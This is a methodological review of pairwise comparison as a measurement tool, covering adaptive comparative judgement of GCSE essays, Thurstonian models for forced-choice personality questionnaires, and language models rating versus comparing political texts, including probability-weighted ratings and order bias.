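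Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested adaptive pairing on English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. One group of examiners compared the essays in adaptive pairs and another in non-adaptive pairs. To find out how far apart the essays really were, Vitello and Bramley also had every essay in a subset compared with every other essay in that subset.

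The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but the full set of comparisons implied only 0.82, so error made up about 18% of the variance instead of 3%. The corrected figure is still higher than the non-adaptive study's 0.70, so adaptive pairing may have had a real advantage. However, the non-adaptive study's scores correlated slightly better with the chief examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one.

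If the geography study was inflated to a similar degree, its scores could not have correlated with the exam marks at much more than 0.70, which would make the observed 0.63 far less puzzling.

### Repairing the software

In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch published a fix for the Digital Assess software. According to Kimbell, their simulations showed that reliability was most inflated in the early rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended pairing essays whose provisional scores are 1.5 to 2.5 apart, instead of 0.67, and not trusting the reliability until judges have completed 15 rounds at a gap of 1.5 or 12 rounds at 2.5.

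Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds would remove the inflation, though a reliability above 0.9 would need 20. Kimbell has a stake in the method because he worked on the original Goldsmiths project, but he also reports that Bramley still doubted whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble.

That doubt seems reasonable, because the repair gives up much of what adaptive pairing was meant to gain. At a gap of 1.5, the better essay should win 82% of the time, and a comparison gives only about 60% as much information as one between equally good essays. At a gap of 2.5, it gives 28%. RM Education, which bought the software, adopted the repair anyway. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reports that No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own.

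Hamilton and Tawn argue that researchers can keep pairing closely matched essays if they calculate the scores differently. Most programs slightly adjust each essay's number of wins so that no score becomes infinite. In simulations with 100 items and 20 rounds, this adjustment worked well for random pairs but left the scores too spread out under Swiss pairing. They got better results with a method that in effect adds a small fraction of a win in each direction between every two items. In the example with four essays, this would include an imaginary draw between A and D, the comparison that adaptive software avoids. They also propose bootstrapping, which estimates the bias through repeated resampling or simulation and then subtracts it, and found that this removed most of the bias.

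### How many comparisons each essay needs

Published recommendations range from 10 comparisons per item to more than 40. Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 assessments and concluded that a reliability of 0.70 requires 10 to 14 comparisons per item and a reliability of 0.90 requires 26 to 37. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, recommend at least 41. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected 101 datasets from several disciplines and found that 10 comparisons per item were generally sufficient.

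Verhavert and colleagues and Kinnear and colleagues looked at when the scores become reliable enough to use, while Crompvoets and colleagues looked at when researchers can trust the reliability statistic itself. In their simulations, 41 comparisons per item were enough for the statistic to fall no more than 0.10 below the true reliability in 95% of cases. Keeping it within 0.05 took 72 comparisons. Both numbers come from the hardest case they simulated, with only 20 items that were close together in quality. They point out that the scores may be good enough well before 41 comparisons, although a researcher can't tell this from the statistic.

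The number of comparisons needed also depends on how much the items differ. Crompvoets and colleagues simulated sets with true variances up to 3 and took 1.59, from a study of 135 argumentative essays, as realistic. Jones and Davies' formula for the error of a score implies that ten comparisons per item against random opponents would give a reliability of roughly 0.5 if the true variance is 0.5, 0.7 if it is 1.59, and 0.8 if it is 3. Replies from two versions of the same chatbot may differ very little in manipulativeness, so ten comparisons each would probably not be enough.

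Researchers also disagree about what counts as reliable enough. Kinnear and colleagues found that scale separation reliability is a reasonable stand-in for agreement between different groups of judges, but only if researchers require 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, compared 150 real GCSE essays in random pairs. Reliability was 0.38 with four comparisons per essay and 0.75 with ten, which is still below the 0.8 threshold. It reached 0.82 with 14 comparisons and 0.87 with almost 19.

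### Better judgments or just more of them?

An essay in a comparison study gets ten or more judgments, while one in an ordinary exam usually gets a single mark from one examiner. Comparison may therefore do better simply because it collects more opinions. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested this with the 150 essays from Vitello and Bramley's study, which 17 other examiners had also marked in the ordinary way.

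The researchers used these marks to create artificial comparisons. For each pair of essays that a judge had compared in the study with random pairs, they took one examiner's marks for both essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then calculated scores from these comparisons and checked how well each method predicted the pupils' English coursework marks and English literature results.

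| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Random pairs | 13.4 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Pairs rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for severity | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
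| Two marks, adjusted for severity | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The rebuilt comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real ones, so seeing two essays together does not seem to have improved the examiners' judgment. The benefit came from the number of judgments and from the statistics used to combine them. Adjusting a single examiner's marks for severity was enough to match adaptive comparison.

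Comparing two essays took about 3.5 minutes, while examiners needed an estimated seven minutes to mark one. But each essay needed so many comparisons that the total time was roughly that of marking it three times, and the result was about as accurate as marking it twice. The correlations come from fewer than 130 pupils, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance.

If the benefit comes from having more judgments, exam boards could also get them through quicker marking. Walland and Benton tested a simplified scheme in which examiners chose a level for content and a level for technical accuracy, but not an exact mark within each level. They checked each method against the pupils' marks for a similar essay in another exam paper.

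| Method | Judgments per essay | Reliability | Correlation with another essay | Hours per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 0.61 to 0.73 (from earlier studies) | 0.60 to 0.64 | 149 |
| Simplified marking | 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 157 |
| Random pairs | 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 304 |
| Random pairs | 18.67 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 568 |

Three simplified marks took about half as long as ten comparisons and predicted the other essay's score equally well. The differences in prediction between comparison and simplified marking were not statistically significant. Walland and Benton used different essays for each method and had to calculate reliability in different ways, so the reliability figures are only roughly comparable.

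They also asked examiners to put packs of ten essays in order. With each essay in seven or eight packs, the reliability was 0.92, the highest in the study, but the scores correlated at only 0.64 with the other essay. Ordinary marks for this set of essays, which was harder to predict, correlated at 0.60, so ranking improved prediction only slightly.

These results weaken the case for comparison where raters already have a good scale. The examiners in both studies were experienced, and their levels came from an established marking scheme. Researchers who want to rate manipulation have no comparable scheme to simplify and no pool of examiners with years of practice using one.

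### What the judges were judging

Marking schemes list what examiners should reward. But judges comparing essays usually get only a short description of the quality they are judging, and decide for themselves how much each part of it matters. They may agree closely and still be responding to something irrelevant, such as neat handwriting.

In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) criticise two common arguments for the method. The first is that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. Kelly et al. find that supporters treat the psychology behind this claim superficially. Benton and Gallacher's rebuilt comparisons are also evidence against the claim, at least for essays. The second argument is that comparison is "intrinsically valid" because it pools experts' views.

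Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied to the second criticism and summarised the reasons for it. It is often unclear who counts as an expert, and non-experts sometimes produce similar scores. Researchers also tend to remove judges who disagree with the rest, which is hard to reconcile with trusting expert opinion.

In Whitehouse and Pollitt's geography study, the software flagged four of the 23 judges as inconsistent with the others. Three of them had no relevant examining experience, and two of those three taught only younger pupils, so they may have been less able to judge the essays. But the software would also flag a judge who had noticed something the others missed. Removing that judge would make the scores more reliable but less valid.

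Jones and Inglis agree that pooling expert opinion is a weak basis for claiming validity, and say this is why they tested it. They cite mainly studies by their own research group. Scores from comparison correlated positively, and often highly, with marks for the same work. Correlations with standard tests of calculus, algebra and statistics were generally modest, which Jones and Inglis attribute to the poor quality of those tests. They may be right, but in that case the tests can't provide much support for comparison either.

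Studies of mathematics compared the choices of research mathematicians with those of postgraduates who had not studied the subject since they were 16. The postgraduates' judgments were unreliable, and their scores correlated only modestly with the mathematicians'. Students who judged one another's work fell between the two groups. If the mathematicians had been rewarding neatness or length, the postgraduates should have been able to do the same.

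Other results from the same group are less reassuring. Writing skill predicted primary pupils' scores for open-ended mathematics, though not those of secondary pupils. The primary pupils' judges apparently rewarded good writing as well as good mathematics, and Jones and Inglis advise researchers to correct for this. In another study, experts said that originality and formal notation had counted in an answer's favour, while errors and untidy presentation had counted against it, although untidiness has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

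Benton and Gallacher checked for a similar shortcut in the GCSE essays and did not find one. Essay length was related to the scores in much the same way whether examiners compared essays or marked them. The scores from random pairs correlated at 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks. Those scores had a reliability of 0.72 in the final analysis, which limited the possible correlation to about 0.85, so the two methods were measuring nearly the same thing.

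This is somewhat reassuring for work that experienced examiners judge from text alone. Benton and Gallacher also cite an older study in which judges compared videos of people taking a spoken English test. The candidates' personality, attractiveness and nationality influenced the choices to some extent. A friendly tone could similarly sway people who compare chatbot replies.

Choosing between two essays also leaves no record of the judge's reasons. Walland (2022), in *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering*, notes that this could concern teachers deciding whether to challenge a mark. Whitehouse and Pollitt partly solved the problem by letting judges type a short comment after each choice. Several judges wrote about the strength of a pupil's argument, although the official marking scheme did not contain the word "argument".

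## Questionnaires that make people choose between statements about themselves

Psychologists also use comparisons to measure the person answering, rather than the things compared, such as words or essays. In a forced-choice questionnaire, a person reads two statements, such as "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail", and picks the one that describes them better. The two statements usually concern different traits, here calmness and conscientiousness. In some questionnaires, the person sees three or four statements at once and picks the one most like them and the one least like them, as in best-worst scaling.

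Researchers who ask users how much they trust a chatbot also rely on self-reports, so they face the same choice of format and many of the same problems.

### Why psychologists introduced the format

Most personality questionnaires ask people to rate each statement, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some people agree with almost anything, even statements that contradict each other. Others mostly choose the ends of the scale, and job applicants can give themselves the highest rating on every desirable trait.

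Forced choice stops people from agreeing with every statement, and a simple choice between two statements gives them no extreme answers to pick. It also makes flattering themselves harder, but only if the two statements are equally flattering. An applicant who has to choose between "I work hard for my goals" and "I stay calm under pressure" cannot claim both, so they have little reason to answer dishonestly.

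The format can also help when people describe someone else. A manager who thinks well of an employee tends to give high ratings for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) cites a study in which managers described employees' behaviour at work. Forced choice raised the correlations between these descriptions and related personal attributes by up to 50%. Users who like a chatbot may similarly give it high ratings for accuracy, honesty and kindness.

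### Two different people with the same scores

The traditional way to score two-statement questions gives a trait one point each time a person picks its statement. Suppose Maria and Tom choose between statements about being calm, organised and sociable. Maria is high on all three traits and Tom is low on all three. For simplicity, assume that how well a statement fits a person equals their level on that trait, from 0 to 10.

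| Trait | Maria's level | Tom's level | Maria's points | Tom's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Organised | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sociable | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Two people who pick calm over organised, calm over sociable, and organised over sociable get identical scores. Each choice gives one point to the chosen trait, so everyone's points add up to three. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, which means they show only how a person's traits rank against one another.

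Ipsative scores can reverse the order of two people on a trait. Suppose Sara's level of calmness is 7 and her levels on two other traits are 8 and 9. She never picks the statement about being calm, so she gets no points for calmness. Tom is much less calm than Sara, but he gets two points because calmness is the highest of his three levels.

The fixed total also creates false relationships between traits, because a point given to one trait can't go to another. If the scores for k traits are equally spread out, their average correlation is always −1/(k − 1). With three traits that is −0.5, even if calm people are more organised than others.

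### How Thurstonian models tell the two apart

In *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) went back to Thurstone's law to get comparable scores out of the same choices. Thurstone used choices to place items on a scale. Their model, known as a Thurstonian item response model, uses choices to place people. It assumes that each statement fits a person more or less well depending on the person's trait level, and that the person picks the one that seems to fit better at that moment:

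P(picks statement 1) = Φ((c + λ₁a − λ₂b) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²))

Here a and b are the person's levels on the two traits, and λ₁ and λ₂ are loadings, which show how strongly each statement depends on its trait. The constant c is the difference in how well the two statements fit people on average, and ψ₁² and ψ₂² are the variances of everything else that affects the fit. Software estimates the values for the statements from everyone's answers, then finds the trait levels that best account for each person's choices.

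If each statement indicates more of its trait and the two loadings are equal, the choice depends only on a − b, the difference between the person's scores on the two traits. Maria and Tom are both one point calmer than they are organised, so no pair of this kind can tell them apart. If one statement instead indicates less of its trait, its loading is negative, and with loadings of the same size the choice depends on a + b.

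Suppose Maria and Tom now choose between "I stay calm under pressure" and "I often lose my paperwork". The paperwork statement's fit is 10 minus the person's score for being organised, which gives 10 − 8 = 2 for Maria and 10 − 3 = 7 for Tom. Maria picks the calm statement (9 against 2), and Tom picks the paperwork one (7 against 4). Their choices now differ because the choice in this pair depends on whether a person's scores for being calm and organised add up to more than 10.

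The difference and the sum together determine the level of each trait. If the difference is 1 and the sum is 17, for example, Maria's levels must be 9 and 8. A single choice shows only whether the difference or the sum is above some threshold, so a questionnaire needs many pairs.

In Brown and Maydeu-Olivares' simulations, the estimated scores were more accurate when some pairs combined statements that pointed in opposite directions. With 12 pairs and two uncorrelated traits, the estimated scores correlated with the true ones at about 0.87 if half of the pairs were of this kind, but at only about 0.6 if every statement pointed towards its trait. When the two traits were positively correlated, the figure for pairs pointing the same way fell to about 0.35, and doubling the number of pairs barely helped.

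Measuring more traits also helps, because a choice is most informative when a person's levels on the two traits are close, and with many traits some are bound to be close. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares concluded that questionnaires that measure many traits don't need opposite pairs, as long as the traits are not strongly positively correlated. But in the simulations in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020), the scores stayed partly ipsative even with 30 traits if all statements pointed the same way, and they were too unreliable in most realistic conditions.

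Answers from real people suggest that the model removes most of the problem but not all of it. In 2012, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares analysed 610 people's answers to a questionnaire on 16 traits relevant to sales and customer service. Its 128 statements were arranged in groups of four, and agreeing with a statement always indicated more of the trait it measured. People rated each statement in a group and then picked the ones most and least like them. One person rated themselves below average on most traits, but the ipsative scores placed many of these traits above average to offset a few very low ones. The Thurstonian scores, calculated from the same choices, again placed most traits below average.

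The researchers also compared the scores of 219 call-centre workers with their bonuses. With ipsative scores, more flexible and more persuasive workers appeared to earn smaller bonuses (correlations of −0.21 and −0.14). With both Thurstonian scores and ratings, every significant correlation was positive.

However, the 16 traits had an average correlation of 0.12 in the Thurstonian scores and 0.21 in the ratings. Making people choose may still have lowered the correlations artificially, or the ratings may have raised them because some people agree with statements regardless of content. We can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

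### Whether people can still fake their answers

Opposite pairs make it possible to compare people's scores, but they are easy to fake. An applicant who wants the job will pick "I stay calm under pressure" over "I often lose my paperwork". *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models* (Bürkner, Schulte and Holling, 2019) argues that statements have to point the same way to be about equally desirable. A questionnaire designer therefore has to balance resistance to faking against the ability to compare people's scores.

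Forced choice limits how far people can raise their scores by faking. Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024), in *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons*, cite a meta-analysis in which faking raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations on forced-choice questionnaires and 0.75 on rating scales. The size of the effect depends on the type of forced choice, though. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, Martínez and Salgado (2021) found that faking raised conscientiousness scores by 1.27 standard deviations on fully ipsative questionnaires, but only 0.49 on quasi-ipsative ones, which don't force everyone's points to add up to the same total. Faking was also weaker among real applicants than in experiments.

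But an employer who wants to hire the best applicants needs them to rank in the same order as they would if they answered honestly, and a smaller rise in the average score doesn't guarantee that. Schulte, Kaup and colleagues tested this with graded comparisons, in which people say how much better one statement fits them than another. They randomly assigned 573 people, most of them students, to rate 42 statements on a 7-point scale or to compare the same statements in 119 pairs on a 9-point scale. Everyone first answered honestly, then read an advertisement for a project manager and answered again as if trying to get the job, with €50 for each of the four best "applicants".

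| Trait | Rise in score, ratings | Rise in score, comparisons | Correlation with honest scores, ratings | Correlation with honest scores, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 2.67 | 2.15 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Extraversion | 2.00 | 1.51 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.97 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.11 | 2.04 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The rises are in standard deviations of the honest scores. Comparisons limited the rises for three of the four traits, but for the same three traits they preserved the ranking of people's honest scores less well than ratings did. Among those who tried hardest to fake, people with higher honest scores on these traits tended to get lower scores as applicants. Schulte and colleagues suspect that this happens because an answer that raises the score on one trait lowers the score on another, and people can't foresee how.

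People faked mainly by choosing the more desirable statement. The difference in desirability between two statements correlated at 0.94 with how far the average answer to that pair shifted. When two statements were equally desirable, the predicted shift was close to zero. But when the researchers recalculated the trait scores from only the 50 best-matched pairs, the scores were no more resistant to faking. They think pairs that nearly everyone had faked in the same way already had little weight in the model.

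The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since the researchers told everyone to fake. Schulte and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 60% of real applicants alter their answers. One earlier study found that ordinary forced choice preserved more of people's honest differences than ratings did, but several others found no consistent advantage.

### Direct comparisons with rating scales

For people who have no reason to fake, ratings are often more reliable than choices. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares gave 438 volunteers 60 statements about five broad personality traits, in groups of three. The volunteers rated the statements in each group on a 5-point scale, then picked the ones most and least like themselves. Ratings were more reliable for every trait (0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.77 for choices) because a 5-point rating gives more information than a yes-or-no preference.

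The choices seemed less affected by people flattering themselves. Agreeableness and openness to new ideas correlated at 0.41 in the ratings but 0.15 in the choices. Both traits are flattering, so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares suggest that some people inflated their ratings of both.

The 2012 study found a smaller gap. The median reliability was 0.85 for ratings, 0.80 for Thurstonian scores and 0.72 for ipsative scores. But 0.80 may be too high, because agreeing with any of the statements indicated more of the trait it measured. When Brown and Maydeu-Olivares simulated five traits with such statements in groups of four, the same method of estimating reliability gave 0.91 when the true value was about 0.75. The error may be smaller with 16 traits. Brown worked for the questionnaire's publisher, SHL, when the two researchers introduced the model.

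*Psychological assessments of paired-comparison and Likert formats* (Nonoda and Okada, 2023) compared paired comparisons with Likert ratings on two psychological questionnaires. Ratings were more reliable and easier to answer. Paired comparisons had better factorial validity, meaning that the answers grouped into traits more closely to the way the designers had intended. The questionnaire with few reversed statements did worse in paired form, as the Thurstonian model would predict.

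Graded answers recover much of the information that a plain choice loses. *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* (2024) compared forced choice and ratings, each with two, four and five answer options. Ratings were more reliable with two options, but the formats were about equally reliable with four or five. Forced choice was less affected by people's habits in using a scale, though respondents found it more demanding. Some of those habits reappeared when forced choice used graded answers, including a moderate tendency to pick the ends of the 4-point scale.

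Graded comparisons can still produce ipsative scores. Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*, simulated 960 combinations of conditions. The scores were reliable and barely ipsative when half of the pairs combined statements pointing in opposite directions. When only 20% of the pairs did so, the scores were less reliable and partly ipsative. Questionnaires with no opposite pairs had the same problems, unless an algorithm had chosen pairs with a suitable combination of loadings. That exception matters for faking because it allows both statements in a pair to be desirable.

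The clearest evidence for comparison comes from a survey experiment on values connected with liberal democracy. People tend to rate nearly all such values as important, so ratings barely distinguish between them. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) compared graded pairs with rating questions modelled on the European Social Survey. The pairs took longer to answer but were more reliable and had higher construct validity, meaning that the scores' relationships with other measures were closer to what theory predicts. Ipsative scores are much less of a problem here because the survey needed only the order in which people prioritise these values.

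In *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training*, Routh, Paramasivam and colleagues (2023) cite three studies in which people answered pairs faster than rating questions. They also warn that things can be hard to compare when they are not obviously comparable. Statements about being calm and being organised are a good example. The total time also depends on the number of questions. Sixty statements make only 30 pairs if each appears once, but Schulte and colleagues used 119 pairs to match or slightly exceed the reliability of 42 ratings.

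### Measuring how much users trust an assistant

Suppose one user's trust in assistants A and B is 9 and 8 out of 10, and another user's is 3 and 2. Both will say they trust A more. A scale built from these comparisons has no zero point either, a limit that *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) also describes. The answers would help a company choose between the two assistants, but they can't show whether the second user would rely on A for anything important.

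Asking more questions of the same kind would not help much. A survey about two assistants measures only two quantities, and they are probably positively correlated because some people trust technology more than others. In Brown and Maydeu-Olivares' simulations, pairs of statements pointing the same way recovered people's true levels worst under these conditions.

An opposite pair could separate the two users, such as "I would act on A's advice without checking it" and "I would check everything B tells me". The first user would probably pick the statement about A, and the second the one about B. But a Thurstonian score of 0 represents the average respondent, so the first user's score would show only that they trust the assistants more than the average respondent does. If everyone in the survey distrusted both assistants, the average respondent would still score 0. Researchers would have to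 add a rating or an anchor question to find out whether users trust either assistant at all.

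## Political texts scored by people and by language models

Researchers can find out how people feel by asking them an open question and having other people judge the answers, instead of giving them rating scales or pairs of statements. Political scientists have had people judge survey answers, campaign advertisements and speeches in this way. Other researchers have since used these judgments to test whether language models score texts better by rating them or by comparing them.

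### Crowd workers and experts

In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, Carlson and Montgomery (2017) trained online workers to compare political texts two at a time, aiming to get reliable scores from non-experts. Some workers read Americans' answers to an open survey question about immigration and chose the answer that expressed more fear, anxiety or worry. Others read advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections and chose the one that was more negative about the candidates it mentioned.

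Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) later reused these data in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. They count 6,489 comparisons of 334 survey answers, about 39 per answer, and 9,489 comparisons of 935 advertisements, about 20 per advertisement. Scores from the workers' choices had a rank correlation of 0.77 with experts' direct ratings for fear of immigration and 0.85 for negativity.

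Workers who only made simple choices put the texts in much the same order as experts did. But there was no third measure to show which order was closer to the truth. The workers compared texts and the experts rated them, so separating the effect of the format from the effect of expertise would take a study in which both groups did both tasks. Even the lower correlation doesn't prove that the groups disagreed about what counts as fear. If each set of scores had a reliability of 0.77, noise would reduce the correlation to 0.77 even if they agreed completely.

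Licht and colleagues cite Carlson and Montgomery as evidence that comparisons measure such properties more reliably than experts' ratings do. The correlations with the experts don't support that claim by themselves.

### Why a model's ratings bunch together

Licht and colleagues gave both sets of texts to language models. They added a third set of 3,499 statements by members of US House committees, which workers had compared for grandstanding (making a political point instead of seeking information). They tested five models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model rated texts from 1 to 9 and, in a separate task, compared them in pairs. For each set, the researchers checked the model's scores for 100 texts against scores calculated from the workers' choices.

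The models' ratings tended to cluster around a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8, whereas the workers' choices spread them along the whole scale. Other models' ratings clustered around different numbers, and even models from the same family often agreed poorly.

One likely cause is that some numbers are far more common than others in models' training text. In one large training collection, the phrase "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". A finer scale doesn't solve the problem, because models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly pick multiples of 5 or 10.

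### Averaging over the probabilities

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A rating normally keeps only the most probable number and discards the rest. Licht and colleagues instead took an average of all nine numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

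score = [1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 9·P(9)] / [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(9)]

P(1) is the probability that the model answers 1, and so on. The denominator corrects for any probability the model gives to answers outside the scale.

Suppose a model's most probable rating for each of two advertisements is 8, with a probability of 55%. For the first advertisement, the model gives a 35% probability to 7 and 10% to 9. For the second, these two probabilities are swapped. The usual method takes the most probable rating and scores both advertisements 8, while averaging the ratings, weighted by probability, gives 7.75 and 8.25.

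Averaging works only if the model spreads its probabilities. Llama-3.3-70B put nearly all the probability on one number, so its averaged scores stayed bunched together. With no examples in the prompt, its averaged ratings of the advertisements still had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the workers' scores, close to the 0.91 of Qwen-2.5-72B. But its typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice Qwen's 0.13. Either model is adequate for ranking advertisements, but only Qwen's scores give a fair idea of how far apart they are.

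### Averaged ratings against comparisons

Paired comparisons produced better scores than the single most probable rating, but averaged ratings generally ranked the texts as well as comparisons or better. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-72B with five examples in the prompt.

| Property | Rank correlation, pairs | Rank correlation, averaged ratings | Typical error, pairs | Typical error, averaged ratings |
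|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The difference for fear of immigration is small enough to be chance. The other two differences are more convincing, especially since the reference scores came from human comparisons, which should have favoured the language model's comparisons if anything. Comparisons did have smaller errors for fear and grandstanding, perhaps partly because the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to calculate both sets of scores, which tends to spread them in a similar way.

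For smaller models, the gap was sometimes much wider. Llama-3.1-8B, also with five examples, reached 0.61 for grandstanding with averaged ratings but only 0.36 with pairs. Ratings also need far fewer prompts, since each of the 935 advertisements takes only one. Licht and colleagues showed each pair in four versions to correct for order effects, so making all the workers' 9,489 comparisons this way would take almost 38,000 prompts.

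Averaging the possible ratings by their probabilities isn't always possible, because companies that offer a model only as an online service often reveal few or none of its probabilities. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, the service returned only the 20 most probable tokens, and for most texts at least one of the nine possible ratings was missing. A researcher could instead ask for a rating many times and average the answers, but this adds little if the model puts 99% of the probability on 8, because it will nearly always answer 8.

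Licht and colleagues did not test prompting models to reason in writing before they answer, because earlier work had found that this can concentrate the probabilities on one answer. Averaging would then give a score close to that answer.

### When the model and the workers disagree

All these correlations use the workers' scores as the standard. Licht and colleagues checked those scores with 60 pairs of survey answers about immigration that the scores and Qwen-2.5-72B's ratings put in clearly opposite orders. Four people, including two of the study's authors, compared the answers in each pair without knowing which answer each method had ranked higher. The majority agreed with the model on 41 pairs and with the workers' scores on one. The other 18 had no winner.

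In one pair, a respondent wrote of being "afraid of who might be getting into this country". The workers' scores ranked this answer as less fearful than one that insisted on keeping English as the country's first language and did not mention fear. Some workers may have confused hostility with fear. The model's prompt, which the researchers based on the original instructions, warned against this mistake.

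The 60 pairs were extreme cases, and the four judges agreed with one another only moderately (alpha = 0.41). Still, some clear errors remained after about 39 comparisons per text. More comparisons of the same kind would make such errors more stable, not correct them.

Licht and colleagues also compared the model's ratings with those of Carlson and Montgomery's experts. For the advertisements, Qwen-2.5-72B's ratings correlated at 0.90 with the experts' ratings and 0.91 with the workers' scores, both higher than the 0.85 correlation between experts and workers. For fear of immigration, the model's ratings correlated more strongly with the workers' scores (0.85) than with the experts' ratings (0.72).

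### Why an advantage in people need not carry over

Paired comparisons improve human judgments partly because they remove errors that arise when some raters are stricter than others or when one rater's standards change over time. A model that rates every text with the same prompt is a single rater, so if it is too strict, it is probably too strict with all the texts. It also starts afresh with each prompt, so an extreme text can't affect the rating of the next one. These errors are therefore much smaller in a model's ratings.

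A model may also have less need for a second text to compare with. *You are an expert annotator* suggests that a model might judge a single text by drawing on the enormous number of texts in its training data. This is conjecture, but it would help explain why model ratings do so well. A model's probabilities for all nine scores also provide information that a person's single rating lacks.

These advantages disappear when a study mixes judges. Small changes to a prompt can shift a model's ratings considerably, and two models can use the same scale very differently. If researchers switch to a newer model halfway through a study, a rise in scores may come from the new judge, as it can when a lenient human rater replaces a strict one.

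### Best-worst choices made by a model

In an earlier test with GPT-3.5, comparison seemed to have a large advantage over rating. *You are an expert annotator* gave the model about 7,100 tweets that people had scored for joy, anger, fear and sadness using best-worst scaling. The model judged the same sets of four tweets as the people had, and in separate tasks it compared pairs of tweets and rated them.

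The model's best-worst scores correlated at 0.78 with the human scores, and its paired comparisons at 0.77, though the researchers tried pairs on only 200 tweets per emotion. The best rating scale reached about 0.62 when the model saw one tweet at a time and 0.66 when it saw four. Some rating scales did far worse. When the prompt asked for a decimal between 0 and 1 without describing the steps, the correlation was below 0.2 for every emotion with one tweet at a time, but averaged 0.64 with four. The researchers did not average over the model's probabilities, so the bunching problem fully affected their ratings.

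The results also depended on which human scores were used. The researchers repeated the test on 1,250 news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100 for six emotions. This time, best-worst scaling did better on three emotions and a rating scale with labelled steps did better on the other three. When the model judged all six emotions in one prompt, as the human raters had done, the rating scale did better on five.

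The likely reason is that the two formats spread scores differently. Most headlines express little emotion, so the human ratings were crowded at the low end, and the model's ratings could be too. Best-worst scaling requires picking the most and least emotional headline from every set, which spreads the scores out even when all four are bland. A model's scores therefore look more accurate when the people it is compared with used the same format. This makes Licht and colleagues' result stronger, because ratings there agreed well with scores from human comparisons.

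Asking the model about six times as many sets of four tweets raised the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.79. Extra judgments from the same model mostly repeat its mistakes, whereas adding people brings in new opinions. In the 40 largest disagreements, GPT-3.5 tended to score tweets higher than people did when the tweets named the emotion, and lower when they only implied it. One bitter remark about revenge scored 0.63 for anger with people and 0.06 with the model. A model that misses implied emotion would probably also miss manipulation that is politely worded.

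### The order and labels of the two texts

A model's choice between two texts can depend on which one it sees first and on what the prompt calls them. Licht and colleagues give an example in which they showed a model the same two texts in all four combinations of order and label:

| Position of text A | Label of text A | Probability of choosing text A |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Text 1" | 99.6% |
| First | "Text 2" | 30.1% |
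| Second | "Text 2" | 80.3% |
| Second | "Text 1" | 65.1% |

Swapping only the labels reverses the choice, so the first row alone is not enough to conclude that text A is overwhelmingly stronger. Licht and colleagues used the average over all four versions, which is 69%.

The Bradley-Terry model shows why close pairs suffer most. A preference for the first position adds a constant b to the difference between the scores:

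P(first text wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂ + b))

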